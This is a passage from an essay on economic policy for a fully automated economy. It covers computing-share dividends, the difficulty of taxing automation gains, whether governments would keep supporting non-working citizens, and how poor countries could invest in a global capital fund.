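Some proposals would distribute computing power instead of money. People could use their share or rent it out to companies. A fixed amount would lose value quickly in Hanson's model, where the price of computing halves every two years. Computing worth $10,000 a year would be worth about $310 a year after ten years. In Restrepo's model each unit of computing keeps its value, so a fixed amount would provide a steady income but would not grow with the economy. A right to a percentage of all computing would be safer, but less diversified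 than a share in a fund that also owned land, mines and robots.

Each of these schemes works less well in a country that owns little of the capital. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) concludes from a model of Britain that the country can afford to support displaced workers only to the extent that it taxes the gains from automation. Those gains may be hard to tax if they go to foreign companies. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* notes that owners could move their capital abroad unless countries cooperated, and mentions a proposal to tax companies according to their sales in each country. That would work in Britain as long as people there could still afford to buy things, but a country whose people had lost their wages and owned no capital would have few sales to tax.

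### Whether governments would keep paying

Governments now need their people to work, both for the tax revenue and to serve as soldiers, police and officials. Spending on schools and hospitals partly pays for itself, because healthy and educated people earn more and pay more tax. Full automation would remove these reasons to look after people. *Forging a New AGI Social Contract* warns that AI could undermine the economic bargain on which society rests. A government that got its revenue from a few owners of machines would have more reason to please those owners than to please people who supplied neither work nor taxes.

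*Minimum Standards for Taking AI Seriously* quotes a similar warning from Amodei about the owners. If the economy grew by 10 to 20 per cent a year and single individuals held appreciable fractions of GDP, he says, the danger would be wealth concentration that "will break society".

Oil states already get much of their revenue without taxing workers, and their record of supporting residents is mixed. Gulf monarchies give their citizens free health care and schooling but give far less to the migrants who do much of the work. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982, but in 2016 the governor roughly halved it to save money. So governments may well support people whose taxes they don't need, but they can exclude those without political rights and cut payments when money is short. All these governments still rely on human police and officials, whereas a fully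 automated state would not.

The most common reply is that people would still have votes. Rich democracies spend a great deal on pensioners, who do no paid work. This is evidence that voters can protect incomes that don't come from work. But pensioners paid taxes for decades, have working relatives and belong to a group that nearly everyone expects to join. Democracy would also have to survive full automation, which would make it much easier to rule without the public's cooperation.

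History offers some encouragement too. In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, the Harvard economist Matthew Weinzierl (2025) points out that governments have redesigned public finance several times in response to major economic changes, creating the welfare state in the late nineteenth century, modern income tax in the early twentieth and value added tax later on. Those reforms came, however, when governments needed workers more than ever. Tabarrok's example of large and rapid compensation is less comforting. When Britain abolished slavery, it paid slaveowners roughly 5 per cent of a year's GDP, while the people who had been forced to work received nothing.

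A government might also support people without capital out of mild goodwill or to avoid unrest, once growth had made that support cheap. This argument is stronger than the claim that owners would need customers, but it depends on very fast growth and doesn't cover the first few years, when support would still be expensive.

Workers have the most bargaining power before automation, so they have good reason to secure shares or legal rights while governments and companies still need their labor. Individually owned assets would probably be harder to take away than a payment that a legislature sets every year. A public fund would be in between, because a government could raid it but would have to do so openly.

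People in poor countries would have the least protection. They can't vote in the countries where most owners live, and their own governments would have little to tax. Poor countries could still buy part of the machine economy in advance. A country that produces $2,700 per person could put $1,000 per person into a global share fund before automation. If capital then earned 45 per cent a year and the fund paid out 5 per cent of its value, each person would receive about $2,700 a year after ten years, as much as the country now produces per person. But the country would have to find more than four months' worth of its output to invest while its people were still poor.
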